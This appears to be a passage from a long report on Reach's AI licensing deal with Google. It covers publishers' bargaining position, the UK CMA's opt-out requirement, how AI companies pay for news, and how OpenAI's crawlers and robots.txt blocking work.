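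### Would refusing together raise the price?

The 3 for joint refusal is the most doubtful number in the table. It is based on the assumption that Google needs the articles enough to pay more for them. Google might be able to answer a question about the pool from the council's website or a BBC report, but it would find it much harder to replace an article if the Manchester Evening News had sent the only reporter to the meeting. Publishers have less bargaining power over national stories because dozens of sites carry them within minutes.

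Danish publishers have come closest to testing the idea. Almost the whole Danish news industry negotiates through one organisation, the DPCMO, which it set up in 2021. The Reuters Institute reported that the DPCMO had interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the extracts they show in search results. They were interim because the DPCMO and Google still disagreed about what the content was worth.

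Danish publishers have had much less success with AI companies. In April 2024 the DPCMO threatened to sue OpenAI unless it agreed a group deal. OpenAI's lawyer then said that further communication would not be productive, according to Rønde (2025), who runs the DPCMO. The DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. No Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI at the time of the Reuters Institute's article.

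Danish publishers have the European right over online reuse of their work, which British publishers lack. That probably helps explain why the search engines agreed to terms. The Danish case suggests that publishers that stay together can get a dominant company to negotiate when the law already gives them something to sell, but they can also wait years and get nothing. If joint refusal were worth less than 1 in the table, two publishers would do better by both signing than by both refusing, and there would be no dilemma.

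### Can publishers hold together?

British publishers would take a legal risk if they agreed to boycott Google or to accept no less than a fixed price, even if their purpose was to stand up to a much larger company. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, with exemptions for agreements that have sufficient benefits. Publishers would take less risk if they developed common technical standards and each set their own price.

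Members of SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, do not license their articles collectively and can make their own deals with AI companies. The Guardian and the Financial Times, both founders of SPUR, are early partners in Google's pilot. SPUR is therefore less of a mutual defence pact than its nickname, "NATO for news", suggests. The nickname came from the Financial Times's Jon Slade (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping*).

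SPUR can therefore do little to stop publishers signing one by one, but it could improve the terms they get later. On 2 October it published a standard for tracking when AI companies retrieve, cite or otherwise use news content, and asked the companies to adopt it (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). With these records, Reach could tell Google how many answers had used the pool story and ask for a price per use. But AI companies would have to agree to supply the data. Madhav Chinnappa, who managed publisher partnerships at Google for 13 years, told Ponsford he was sceptical that SPUR could persuade them.

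Chinnappa preferred a plan that relies less on their cooperation. Publishers would block crawlers and jointly sell subscriptions to a data feed of their articles. They would control the feed, so they could count requests themselves. He saw no conflict between joining such a scheme and signing an individual deal. The RSL Collective, a non-profit licensing body, has a similar plan to offer a licence to all its members' content at one price. The Reuters Institute put the collective's membership at about 1,500 media organisations, including the Guardian and People Inc, but the licensing plan was not yet active.

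In March, Reach had hesitated over the cost of joining the AI licensing coalition SPUR. The cost depends on the type of membership. Founder members pay higher fees and sit on the board, Tobitt (2026) explained in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*, a June report on almost 20 publishers joining. More than 40 others joined in October, Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. That brought the total to more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times in *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

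There is no public sign that Reach has joined the coalition. *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (Owen, 2026) listed the other board members when DMGT, the Daily Mail's owner, joined the board in November, and Reach was not among them. Coverage of the coalition's expansions named only some of the new recruits, so Reach could have become an ordinary member without attracting notice.

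Waiting to join SPUR would make some commercial sense for Reach, which was cutting editorial jobs when the October members signed up. If SPUR persuades AI companies to report how they use articles, publishers outside the coalition will probably benefit too. But this is another version of the dilemma, because SPUR would have no money or staff if every publisher waited for the others to pay.

### Does it matter that the deals end?

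Google's deals reportedly last two years, so publishers should face the same choice again, and this repetition can make refusal worthwhile. Suppose Reach and its rival are both refusing, but each would respond to the other signing by signing in every later round. A publisher that signs first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1, but gets 1 instead of 3 in each later round, a loss of 2 each time.

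How much the later losses matter depends on the weight, *w*, that the publisher gives to each round compared with the one before. This weight is close to 1 if the publisher cares equally about now and later and is certain of another round, and close to 0 if it needs cash immediately or doubts that Google will come back. The later losses add up to 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ and so on, which equals 2*w*/(1 − *w*) and is larger than the immediate gain of 1 whenever *w* is greater than one third.

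So the publishers would not have to be especially patient, but they would have to believe there would be another round of negotiations. Ponsford's source doubted it, warning that Google might win the consumer AI market within two years and would then have no need to pay. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next thought the wider online publishing market faced an existential threat over the same period, and a publisher that may not survive until the next negotiation has good reason to take the money now.

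The calculation also assumes that the two publishers start by refusing. In reality, dozens of companies were involved, many of their deals were secret, and some of the largest had signed before Reach did. Reach could not have punished those early signers by holding out, and it would have gone without the fee.

### What the CMA now requires

The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, has since changed the choice. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA impose binding conduct requirements on the company. It imposed one about publishers' content on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the legal text, and its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains the reasons.

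The CMA requires Google to give publishers effective controls to keep pages it collected for search out of its generative AI. The controls must cover training and grounding, both for AI features within search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, and for services outside it, such as the Gemini assistant. The CMA added fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, after publishers warned that Google could otherwise use it to get round an opt-out. Google does not have to remove articles from models it trained before the publisher opted out.

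Most of the requirement came into force on 3 December 2026. From that date, a publisher should be able to keep a whole section of its website out of the answers that Google grounds in search. Control over single pages follows on 3 March 2027. Reach could then, in principle, withhold the pool story and leave in a celebrity story that every other tabloid has. This would let publishers charge separately for their exclusive reporting, unless they have already sold it as part of a larger package.

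The controls are less flexible in other ways. For example, a publisher can't stay in AI Overviews and leave AI Mode. Will Hayter, who runs digital markets at the CMA, defended this in an interview, saying the CMA had not thought separate controls were necessary to achieve "more effective negotiations" between publishers and Google (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette meets the UK civil servant trying to regulate Google*).

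Google must not prevent publishers from using the controls or penalise them for doing so, for example by moving their pages down the ordinary search results. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) summarises a separate requirement that Google rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Reach would still have trouble proving a breach, because a penalty could look to it much like what happened in 2025, when Google's Discover feed stopped sending it readers and it could not explain why.

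The notice doesn't settle whether Google may exclude a publisher from its paid pilot for opting out, as it had reportedly threatened to do. Exclusion looks like a penalty in the everyday sense. But the ban's examples concern how Google treats pages in search, and the CMA wants Google to pay for content, which implies that Google may pay more to publishers that leave their articles available.

The requirement applies to what Google shows people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. It therefore covers Reach's Irish titles when someone in London uses AI Mode, but not when someone in Dublin does. Google planned to make its new controls available globally, according to Stan (2026) in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. If it does, the controls would also apply to searches in Dublin.

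Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves. Under the CMA's rule, Googlebot still copies the page, and Google must then honour the publisher's setting. The CMA judged separate crawlers more expensive and said it would have to monitor Google's internal systems in either case. It also left an exception for open-source datasets, so Google may still obtain articles from them that publishers have withheld.

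The requirement does not oblige Google to pay. DMG Media, the Daily Mail's publisher, and the consumer group Which? had asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that it would watch whether publishers could secure fair payment and would bring forward further measures "if needed". Google must, however, provide figures on how people engage with a publisher's content in its AI search features, which should help publishers work out what to charge.

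The CMA will also treat deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign that the requirement is working. Google could cite Reach's deal as evidence that the market needs no payment rule, but a very low price would support the opposite conclusion. The CMA has powers to obtain information, so it could learn the price despite Google's non-disclosure agreements.

### How the requirement changes the payoffs

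The main change is that a publisher can refuse AI use with less risk to its ordinary search visits. In the table, this improves Reach's result from refusing, whatever the rival does. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| | Rival refuses | Rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach signs | 4 | 1 |
| Reach refuses, without protection | 3 | 0 |
| Reach refuses, protection worth 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
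| Reach refuses, protection worth 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Signing was better for Reach by 1 in both columns, so the protection changes its decision only if it is worth more than 1. If it is worth 0.5, Reach still signs. If it is worth 1.5, Reach refuses whatever the rival does, and a rival in the same position also refuses. A regulator can therefore do some of what a boycott would do, without asking competitors to coordinate.

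It is unclear whether the real protection is large enough. According to Google's explanation in InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), a publisher that opts out gets no visits or appearances from Google's AI features, but its ordinary ranking should not suffer. Google can still use the rival's article about the pool in an AI Overview at the top of the page. The link to the Manchester Evening News would keep its place underneath, where fewer people might click on it. Some respondents told the CMA that this might make publishers feel unable to opt out.

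Google could also raise its offer. If the opt-out makes refusal more attractive, a higher fee would make signing attractive again, and publishers would benefit without ever opting out. This is roughly what the CMA hopes for. But the opt-out gives publishers leverage only if they are able to use it, and Ponsford warned that the secret deals could make the ruling largely irrelevant if most publishers signed away their new rights.

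Reach announced its deal about seven weeks before the requirement came into force. It already knew the start date, and Google had been testing a control with some UK websites since June. Reach may have judged that the opt-out would not be worth much, or used the prospect of it to negotiate a better price. If Google's terms were as fixed as Ponsford reported, though, Reach may have had no chance to negotiate.

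### What Reach gains by signing

Refusing can cost a publisher money now, even if it expects a better offer later. Google was reportedly offering the new deals to its existing Showcase partners, and Kint said these publishers have the Showcase money in their annual budgets. A publisher that lost it would be "probably doing layoffs", he told Ponsford, and one that sued Google could face legal costs in the hundreds of millions. Kint thinks the deals are bad for the industry but expects very few publishers to refuse them. Reach has falling digital revenue and large pension payments due, so it has an obvious reason to take cash now.

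A contract also gives Google permission to do what publishers say other companies do without asking. One publisher told Ponsford that Google was at least talking to them and trying to establish a legal basis for AI scraping. Reach can set limits in a contract and complain of a breach if Google exceeds them, which it can't do when a company copies its articles without an agreement. This advantage is smaller if the permission is very broad or if Reach has given up the right to sue over earlier copying.

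The American magazine publisher People Inc has also chosen not to block Google for now. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told The Wall Street Journal in July that blocking Google's crawlers entirely was "100% on the table". *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in August he told investors the balance "definitely" favoured the status quo. Google still supplied about 21% of visits to People Inc's 19 core brands, down from roughly two thirds at its peak. Vogel said he would like to block only the AI uses, but that in the United States this would also block search.

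Vogel gives good reasons to stay in Google search, but they are weaker reasons for a British publisher to let Google use its articles in AI, because the CMA has now ordered Google to separate the two choices for UK users. People Inc's situation is evidence of how much Google's remaining traffic matters, even to a company that gets most of its visits elsewhere and is openly considering a block.

Reach may also be able to leave the deal later. One publisher described a contract with a 90-day exit. If Reach's contract has the same term, and Reach had given notice on 3 December, when the CMA's requirement came into force, it could have left on 3 March 2027, the day publishers are due to get control over single pages. It could then have negotiated again with more to withhold, but without Google's money during the talks.

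## Can the Google deal be a template for other AI companies?

Other AI companies could easily copy the length of the Google deal and perhaps its loose promise to test new features together, but little else, because most of the terms are secret. Google also has reasons to pay publishers that OpenAI doesn't. Reach's agreement with Amazon, which pays according to use, is a more obvious template, and North described it in almost those words in March.

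### What a template has to settle

If another AI company asked Reach for its standard contract to use the swimming pool story, the contract would have to specify whether the company could train a model on the story, retrieve it to answer residents' questions, show an extract or turn it into an audio briefing. The article overviews that Google has tested appear on publishers' pages in Google News, so the part of Google's contract covering them would be of little use to a company without a news service.

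The contract also needs a unit of payment, because a "price per use" means very little until the two sides define a use. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets a website add licence terms to its robots.txt file. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* lists pay-per-crawl and pay-per-inference among the options. Under pay-per-inference, an AI company pays only when it uses the content to produce an answer. If the company collects the pool story once, stores it and uses it in 1,000 answers, Reach gets one payment under pay-per-crawl and 1,000 under pay-per-inference.

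They also have to agree how long the permission lasts, how either side can end it early, and what the company must then do with its stored copies.

Attribution needs a rule too, covering whether an AI answer names the Manchester Evening News and links to it. A link can also bring in business. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a request-a-quote button inside the AI answer, so someone searching for a plumber can become a sales lead for Yelp. That example comes from The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), an interview with Rob Kelly, a media commentator who tracks these deals. Reach, which is trying to sell digital subscriptions, might want a subscribe button in the same place.

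Payment by use also depends on records held by the AI company, so a publisher needs a right to see the figures and some way of checking them. In Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping*, Matt Rogerson, the Financial Times's head of public policy, said that the data OpenAI shared with the newspaper had been useful, but that what publishers could see in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, was still opaque. He was speaking before the Financial Times joined Google's AI pilot and before the CMA required Google to supply more figures. Even so, OpenAI may have little to learn from Google's contract about sharing data with publishers.

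### How AI companies pay

In a staff memo quoted in Press Gazette's running list of AI deals and lawsuits, North wrote that the Amazon deal "has potential as a repeatable model" because it was "not just one flat fee for universal access". He said payment by use gave Reach more control over its content and, "crucially, more visibility". He presumably meant that Amazon has to tell Reach how often it uses the articles to work out what it owes.

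Buttle expected Google to pay a flat fee. If it does, North has recommended that other AI companies use the kind of payment he was pleased to avoid with Amazon.

North wrote that, under the Amazon deal, Reach's content "supports" the Nova model and is a source for Alexa's answers, but "supports" could mean training, grounding or both. It is also unclear whether Amazon pays a set price for each use or divides a fixed sum among publishers. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Perplexity set up a fixed pool of $42.5m to divide among publishers according to how often people and its software use their content. If use of every publisher's articles doubled, Reach's income from Amazon would double under a price per use but stay the same under a fixed pool.

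Amazon has used more than one kind of licensing deal. In May 2025 it agreed to license articles from The New York Times, its cooking app and its sports site for a reported $20m to $25m a year. The deal lets Amazon train AI models on the content and use summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) noted that the Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft when it signed. Like Reach, it was licensing content to one AI company while in dispute with another.

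Meta's deals are the clearest examples of a fixed fee. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal, The Times and The Sun, up to $50m a year for at least three years. "Up to" suggests that part of the money depends on conditions. Meta's AI tools can use the archives of News Corp's American and British titles and retrieve their new articles. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta's partners have disclosed little about how their deals work, but an executive at People Inc called its agreement a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

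OpenAI's deals with publishers have often combined money with access to its technology. Under the Guardian's deal, announced in February 2025, OpenAI pays the newspaper to use short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT, with credit, and lets the newspaper build products with OpenAI's tools. Axios signed a similar three-year deal and used OpenAI's funding to open four local newsrooms. Such deals are hard to value because the tools are worth little to a publisher that wouldn't otherwise have bought them. Reach already has its own AI software for journalists and advertising staff, so it might prefer cash.

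OpenAI has offered publishers very different sums. Press Gazette's list cites reports that in 2024 OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1m and $5m a year to train on their work, while News Corp's deal was worth more than $250m over five years, or over $50m a year. Future, a British magazine publisher, said its payment from OpenAI was "not financially material". A publisher could therefore agree to the same terms as News Corp on everything but price and be paid about a fiftieth as much.

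Microsoft has chosen a marketplace, in which publishers offer their content and AI companies pay to use it. The Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc were among its launch partners, and Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer. Microsoft wants to admit other buyers, who could then use content without negotiating a separate contract with every publisher. North has a similar long-term idea. He told investors in July, Meier reported, that AI companies might one day buy content much as advertisers buy space through real-time auctions.

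| Deal | How the AI company pays | Price | Length | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and Amazon, 2026 | According to use | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nova model and Alexa's answers |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Annual fee | Up to $50m a year | At least three years | Archive and new articles in Meta's AI tools |
| Guardian and OpenAI, 2025 | Money plus OpenAI's technology | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Summaries and extracts in ChatGPT |
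| People Inc and Microsoft, 2025 | Per use, through a marketplace | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Copilot, with other buyers possible |
| Reach and Google, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About two years, according to North | "Enhanced content rights" |

A newer arrangement comes closer to a template than any of these. In November 2026 the RSL Collective, which is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective, announced Yahoo as its first customer. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays a single fee to use the collective's content in its AI search engine, Scout. The amount is secret, but it depends on revenue, so publishers should receive more if Yahoo's business grows, and a new AI company with few customers would pay less.

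The collective then divides the money by rules it worked out with its publishers. The main factors are how much content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher, according to Deck (2026), quoting Guaglione's article for Nieman Lab, a website about journalism. Using an article only to check a fact might earn the publisher a smaller share. These rules cover the unit of payment and how attribution affects the amount, but Google and Reach have disclosed neither for their deal.

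Joining should also suit a company short of money. WAN-IFRA (2026), the international news publishers' association, reported that the collective charges no membership fee and instead keeps a percentage of the licence income. But signing one customer of Yahoo's size doesn't show that OpenAI or Google would accept the same terms.

### Fixed fee or price per use?

Suppose an AI company offers Reach a choice between £3m a year and 1p each time it uses a Reach article in an answer. These figures are invented. The two offers are worth the same at 300 million uses a year. Reach earns more from the fixed fee below that number and more from the price per use above it.

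Answers can also replace visits to Reach's sites. If one answer in five replaces a visit that would have earned 2p from advertising, Reach loses an average of 0.4p per answer, regardless of how the AI company pays.

| Uses a year | Fixed fee | Price per use | Fixed fee less lost advertising | Price per use less lost advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | £3.0m | £1.5m | £2.4m | £0.9m |
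| 300 million | £3.0m | £3.0m | £1.8m | £1.8m |
| 600 million | £3.0m | £6.0m | £0.6m | £3.6m |
| 900 million | £3.0m | £9.0m | −£0.6m | £5.4m |

With a fixed fee, the AI company bears the risk that few people ask about Reach's stories, and Reach bears the risk that many do. Reach's advertising losses grow with use while the fee stays the same, and above 750 million uses the fee no longer covers them. With a price per use, Reach earns less if use falls, but the payment rises with its advertising losses. This is the strongest argument for the Amazon model, although it assumes that the deal causes the lost visits. If the AI company would otherwise have answered from the BBC's version of the story, Reach would have lost the visits anyway and been paid nothing.

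A price per use also gives the AI company a reason to use Reach's articles less. It could send questions about the pool to a free source, such as the council's website, and pay only when it had no alternative. A fixed fee has the opposite effect, because each extra use costs the company nothing in licence fees. Reach could protect itself with a guaranteed minimum payment. With a minimum of £1.5m, Reach would receive that amount however little the company used its articles, plus 1p for each use above 150 million.

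Revenue sharing has a similar weakness when the product earns very little. ProRata, a start-up that supplies AI search tools to publishers' websites, promises to share half of its revenue from answers with the publishers whose work it used. Kelly said that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers.

The difference in income between a fixed fee and a price per use depends on the length of the contract. Suppose use starts at 200 million a year and doubles annually. Both bring in £6m over the first two years, but over five years the fixed fee brings in £15m and the price per use £62m. If use instead starts at 400 million a year and halves annually, both still bring in £6m over the first two years, but over five years the price per use brings in £7.75m against the fixed fee's £15m.

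So by accepting a five-year fixed fee, Reach would be betting that use won't grow much, while a two-year fee would let it ask for more before it has lost a great deal. North's preference for a short term is sensible if he expects people to get more of their news from AI. It is less attractive if he doubts that the AI company will still need Reach in two years, because the company can use the renewal to pay less or walk away. Reach also needs to know how much Google has used its work to set a sensible new price.

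### What other companies might copy

Another buyer could accept the two-year term more readily than any other part of the Google deal. It limits how much either side can lose from a mistake, at least where the permission covers answers and not training. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI, which dates from 2024, will keep its original terms until 2029 unless the companies renegotiate.

The deal also shows other AI companies that a large buyer is willing to pay for Reach's journalism, which helps North in a negotiation. But the Amazon deal had already shown this, and neither deal has a public price. OpenAI can't tell whether Google is paying £500,000 or £10m, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent North from saying. Reach's negotiators can still reuse what they learned, but if they tell OpenAI that Google accepted a certain clause, OpenAI can't verify it.

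More than 400 publications have already joined Google's programme, apparently on similar terms, so its contract has worked as a template in a different sense. This is evidence that many publishers will accept a contract from a single buyer. North needs several AI companies to accept Reach's contract, which is harder because they can usually find another source for a national story.

People Inc's experience suggests that the buyer has more influence than the publisher over the form of payment. Meta pays People Inc a flat fee, Microsoft pays by use, and OpenAI's deal includes technology. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that OpenAI's tools would help improve People Inc's system for targeting advertisements. Amazon's different terms for Reach and The New York Times are a partial exception, and probably reflect how much Amazon wanted the Times.

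Changes in what AI companies buy also make it hard to write one contract for all of them. Kelly had recorded 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, and The Media Copilot summarised the trend as a move away from training. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas Kelly now considers it the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real fall may be smaller than the gap between those figures. Kelly doesn't think training is finished, but he thinks the money is moving towards answers, where payment by use is easier to arrange. A Google contract that bundles training with grounding, as Ponsford reported of the UK offers, would be a rather outdated model for a company that only wants to look up today's news.

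Google's control of search is a more serious obstacle. A publisher that refused Google risked losing search visits, and a competition regulator, the CMA, is watching whether Google pays fairly. OpenAI has no comparable control over Reach's traffic, and the CMA's conduct requirement doesn't apply to it. Reach can therefore turn down a poor offer from OpenAI without endangering its place in Google's results. But OpenAI is also free of much of the pressure that may have led Google to negotiate.

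OpenAI shares one of Google's possible motives, the wish to avoid lawsuits. Folha, the Brazilian newspaper that settled with OpenAI, is the best precedent for a publisher signing with Google first and OpenAI afterwards. It was among the first members of Google's pilot in December 2025 and had a commercial agreement with OpenAI by June 2026. But Folha had sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the lawsuit probably contributed more to that agreement than Google's example did.

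### Has OpenAI already bought enough British news?

Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google partnerships manager, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign with only one publisher in each country, usually the biggest. If this were a rule, Reach would have no chance of a deal, because the Financial Times signed with OpenAI in 2024.

The pattern fits parts of continental Europe fairly well. OpenAI's partners there include Le Monde in France, Prisa in Spain and Axel Springer in Germany. It doesn't fit the United States or the UK. OpenAI has signed about ten news and magazine companies in the United States. In the UK, it signed the Financial Times, followed by Future in December 2024 and the Guardian in February 2025. It also has a deal with News Corp, whose British newspapers include a direct rival of the Mirror.

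So OpenAI doesn't limit itself to one British publisher, but it already has four suppliers of national news, and Reach's account of a speech in Parliament would be a fifth. None of the four has a large network of British regional newspapers, and they would miss stories like the one about the pool. OpenAI's support for Axios's local newsrooms suggests that it sees some value in local reporting, even if that deal was also good publicity.

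Timing may matter more than geography. Press Gazette's list has no new OpenAI agreement with a news publisher between The Washington Post's in April 2025 and the end of May 2026, when the list ends. The Folha settlement became known soon after that. OpenAI may have signed others privately, but it seems much less interested in announcing news deals than it used to be. Reach is seeking a deal at a time when OpenAI is buying less eagerly than it was two years ago.

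A settlement between OpenAI and The New York Times could change that. Kelly predicts one before OpenAI goes public, and expects it to let the Times sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers. Other publishers would study such a deal much more closely than Reach's agreement with Google, especially if the terms were disclosed.

### Who might sign next?

No Reach deal with Meta, Microsoft or any other AI company appears to have become public since the Google announcement in October. In July, North said Reach was working to close deals with other major platforms in the second half of the year. Google was presumably one of them, and the plural implies at least one more.

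Meta is a plausible candidate for a similar deal. North said in March that Reach had had good conversations with Meta. He mentioned Google in the same sentence, and Google has since signed. Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse, in the UK in late November. As Davies pointed out, each new country brings users who ask about local news, sport and politics, and Meta has so far responded by paying publishers. Reach covers all three subjects, and in many British towns it has more reporters than any of Meta's known partners.

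If Meta signs, it will more likely offer Reach a fixed fee like those it has given News Corp and People Inc than adopt Google's contract. Reach would then have three large AI customers, and at least two of them would pay in different ways.

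## How could OpenAI obtain Reach's articles, and can Reach stop or prove it?

OpenAI's crawlers might have copied the swimming pool story directly from the Manchester Evening News website. OpenAI could also have found it in a public web archive, bought it from a company that scrapes websites, or taken it from another site that carries Reach's work. Reach can control visits to its own sites fairly well, but it has almost no control over the other routes. It can prove some visits from its own records, but it would probably need OpenAI's records to prove that a particular article was used in training.

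### OpenAI's own crawlers

OpenAI lists four programs that visit websites. Each gives its own name when it requests a page, so a website can treat them differently.

| Name | Purpose | Does OpenAI say it follows robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models | Yes |
| OAI-SearchBot | Finds pages to show in ChatGPT's search answers | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User | Opens a page in response to a user's request | The rules "may not apply" |
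| OAI-AdsBot | Checks pages that advertisers submit for ads on ChatGPT | Yes |

Reach could allow OAI-SearchBot, so that ChatGPT can link to the pool story, and block GPTBot. If it allows both, OpenAI may crawl the story once and use the same copy for search and training.

ChatGPT-User is harder to refuse. When a resident asks ChatGPT whether the pool is closing, this program may open the Manchester Evening News page at that moment. OpenAI reasons that rules written for automatic crawling may not apply because a person started the visit. This argument is weaker for ChatGPT than for a web browser, because a browser shows the resident Reach's page and its advertisements, while ChatGPT may show only an answer.

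OpenAI's documentation used to imply that ChatGPT-User followed robots.txt too. The company dropped that wording on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. If Reach's letter complains about visits by ChatGPT-User, their dates may matter.

Chris Dicker, chief executive of the company that owns the British technology site Trusted Reviews, told Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers versus bots*, that OpenAI had sent the site 1.6 million requests in one day, apparently around the end of 2024, despite a robots.txt notice barring it. The site went down several times. ChatGPT sent it about 300 visitors that day, or one for every 5,300 requests.

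The requests were apparently made to answer users' questions, which suggests they came from ChatGPT-User. No review site has close to 1.6 million reviews, so the bots must have requested many pages repeatedly. By June 2026 Trusted Reviews was receiving about 200,000 visits a day from all bots, not just OpenAI's.

### Copies from other places

Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been copying web pages since 2008, billions a month, and gives the archive away. The New York Times said in its lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. If Common Crawl copied a Mirror article in 2015, OpenAI could have trained on it without sending a crawler to the Mirror.

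In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, tried to close this route by sending Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. It demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing its members' protected articles and remove those already in the archive (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Publishers can already ask Common Crawl to leave them out, and it keeps a public list of those that have. Digital Content Next questioned whether Common Crawl was honouring these requests.

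Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles published by The New York Times and a group of Danish publishers, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that both sets were still available. Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, denied lying to publishers. He said Common Crawl began removals promptly and had never claimed that the work was instantaneous or complete. Even if Common Crawl removed everything, OpenAI could keep whatever it had already downloaded.

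Commercial scrapers are harder to detect. Dicker named ten that had visited Trusted Reviews, and Ponsford wrote that they appeared to sell AI developers what they copied. Tobitt (2026) explained in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* that some scrapers pose as human readers or as Google's crawler, which few publishers dare to block. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has bought Reach's articles from these scrapers.

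OpenAI could also get Reach's articles from Reach's customers, the outlets that republish them, as North pointed out to Tobitt in March. If one of these outlets allows every AI crawler, GPTBot could collect the pool story there while fully complying with the Manchester Evening News's robots.txt. The customers' contracts, which are private, determine whether they may let AI companies copy the story.

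Other free, advertising-funded publishers have the same problem. Ziff Davis, the American owner of CNET and Mashable, also earns money from licensing and syndication, according to the *Opinion and Order* (2025) in its litigation with OpenAI.

According to its *Privacy Notice*, Reach also licenses content directly to "global technology providers" for developing and fine-tuning AI models, among other purposes. The notice doesn't name them, but it is the clearest public sign that Reach sells training rights. If it does, its dispute with OpenAI is about permission and payment rather than training itself.

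### What robots.txt can do

Reach can ask OpenAI to stay away by adding a few lines to the robots.txt file on each of its websites:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

"User-agent" introduces the crawler's name, and the slash after "Disallow" means every page on the site. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust to a change. After that, OpenAI will not use the site in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still show a plain link.

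OpenAI says that website owners can opt out and that it respects their choice. In a help page for advertisers, it says that if robots.txt refuses access, "crawling will stop immediately". Dicker's account is hard to reconcile with this, unless OpenAI doesn't count ChatGPT-User as a crawler. Search Engine World (2026) reported that OpenAI also plans to support a new signal that would let a site refuse training by several AI companies at once.

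The training opt-out is rather weakly worded. OpenAI says that refusing GPTBot "indicates" that the company should not train on a site's content. This is not quite a promise to discard a copy of the pool story from Common Crawl, and it doesn't cover a copy on a customer's website at all. The opt-out also doesn't remove anything from models that OpenAI has already trained.

A publisher can also make mistakes in its robots.txt file. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, said his organisation had found many typos and other errors in these files. He still thought it was "never too late to block", because AI companies have to keep coming back for fresh information (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots*). The need for fresh information is greater for news than for most other subjects.

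Reach was slow to tell AI crawlers to stay out of its sites. OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023 and told websites how to refuse it, and The New York Times, Reuters and CNN soon did, according to Axios' *Major websites are blocking AI crawlers from accessing their content* (2023). In February 2024, every Reach site that Press Gazette checked still let AI crawlers in, Maher reported in *Revealed* (2024).

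By January 2026 this had changed. The Mirror, the Express and the Daily Record were blocking training crawlers and some of those that fetch pages for live answers, according to *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* by BuzzStream, a marketing software company. BuzzStream grouped different AI companies' crawlers together, so its summary doesn't show which of OpenAI's crawlers Reach was blocking. Reach may have changed its settings since.

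Reach doesn't seem to have posted a notice by early 2024, so if GPTBot copied the Mirror then, it probably didn't violate one. Publishers would reply that they don't need to post one. Digital Content Next's lawyers told Common Crawl that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime".

### Stronger barriers

A network provider can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the publisher's server. Cloudflare, the best-known company offering this service, hosts about 20% of the web, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new domains unless they had permission or paid. Press Gazette noted that publishers could still allow crawlers from companies they had deals with. Reach could use such a service to block OpenAI's crawlers while allowing Amazon's.

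This works only if the provider recognises the bot. A publisher can block the bots it knows about, or block everything except an approved list. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reported that when People Inc switched to an approved list, the number of programs it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to over 30,000, so its old list had missed most of them. But a scraper that convincingly imitates a person using Chrome can get past either kind of block.

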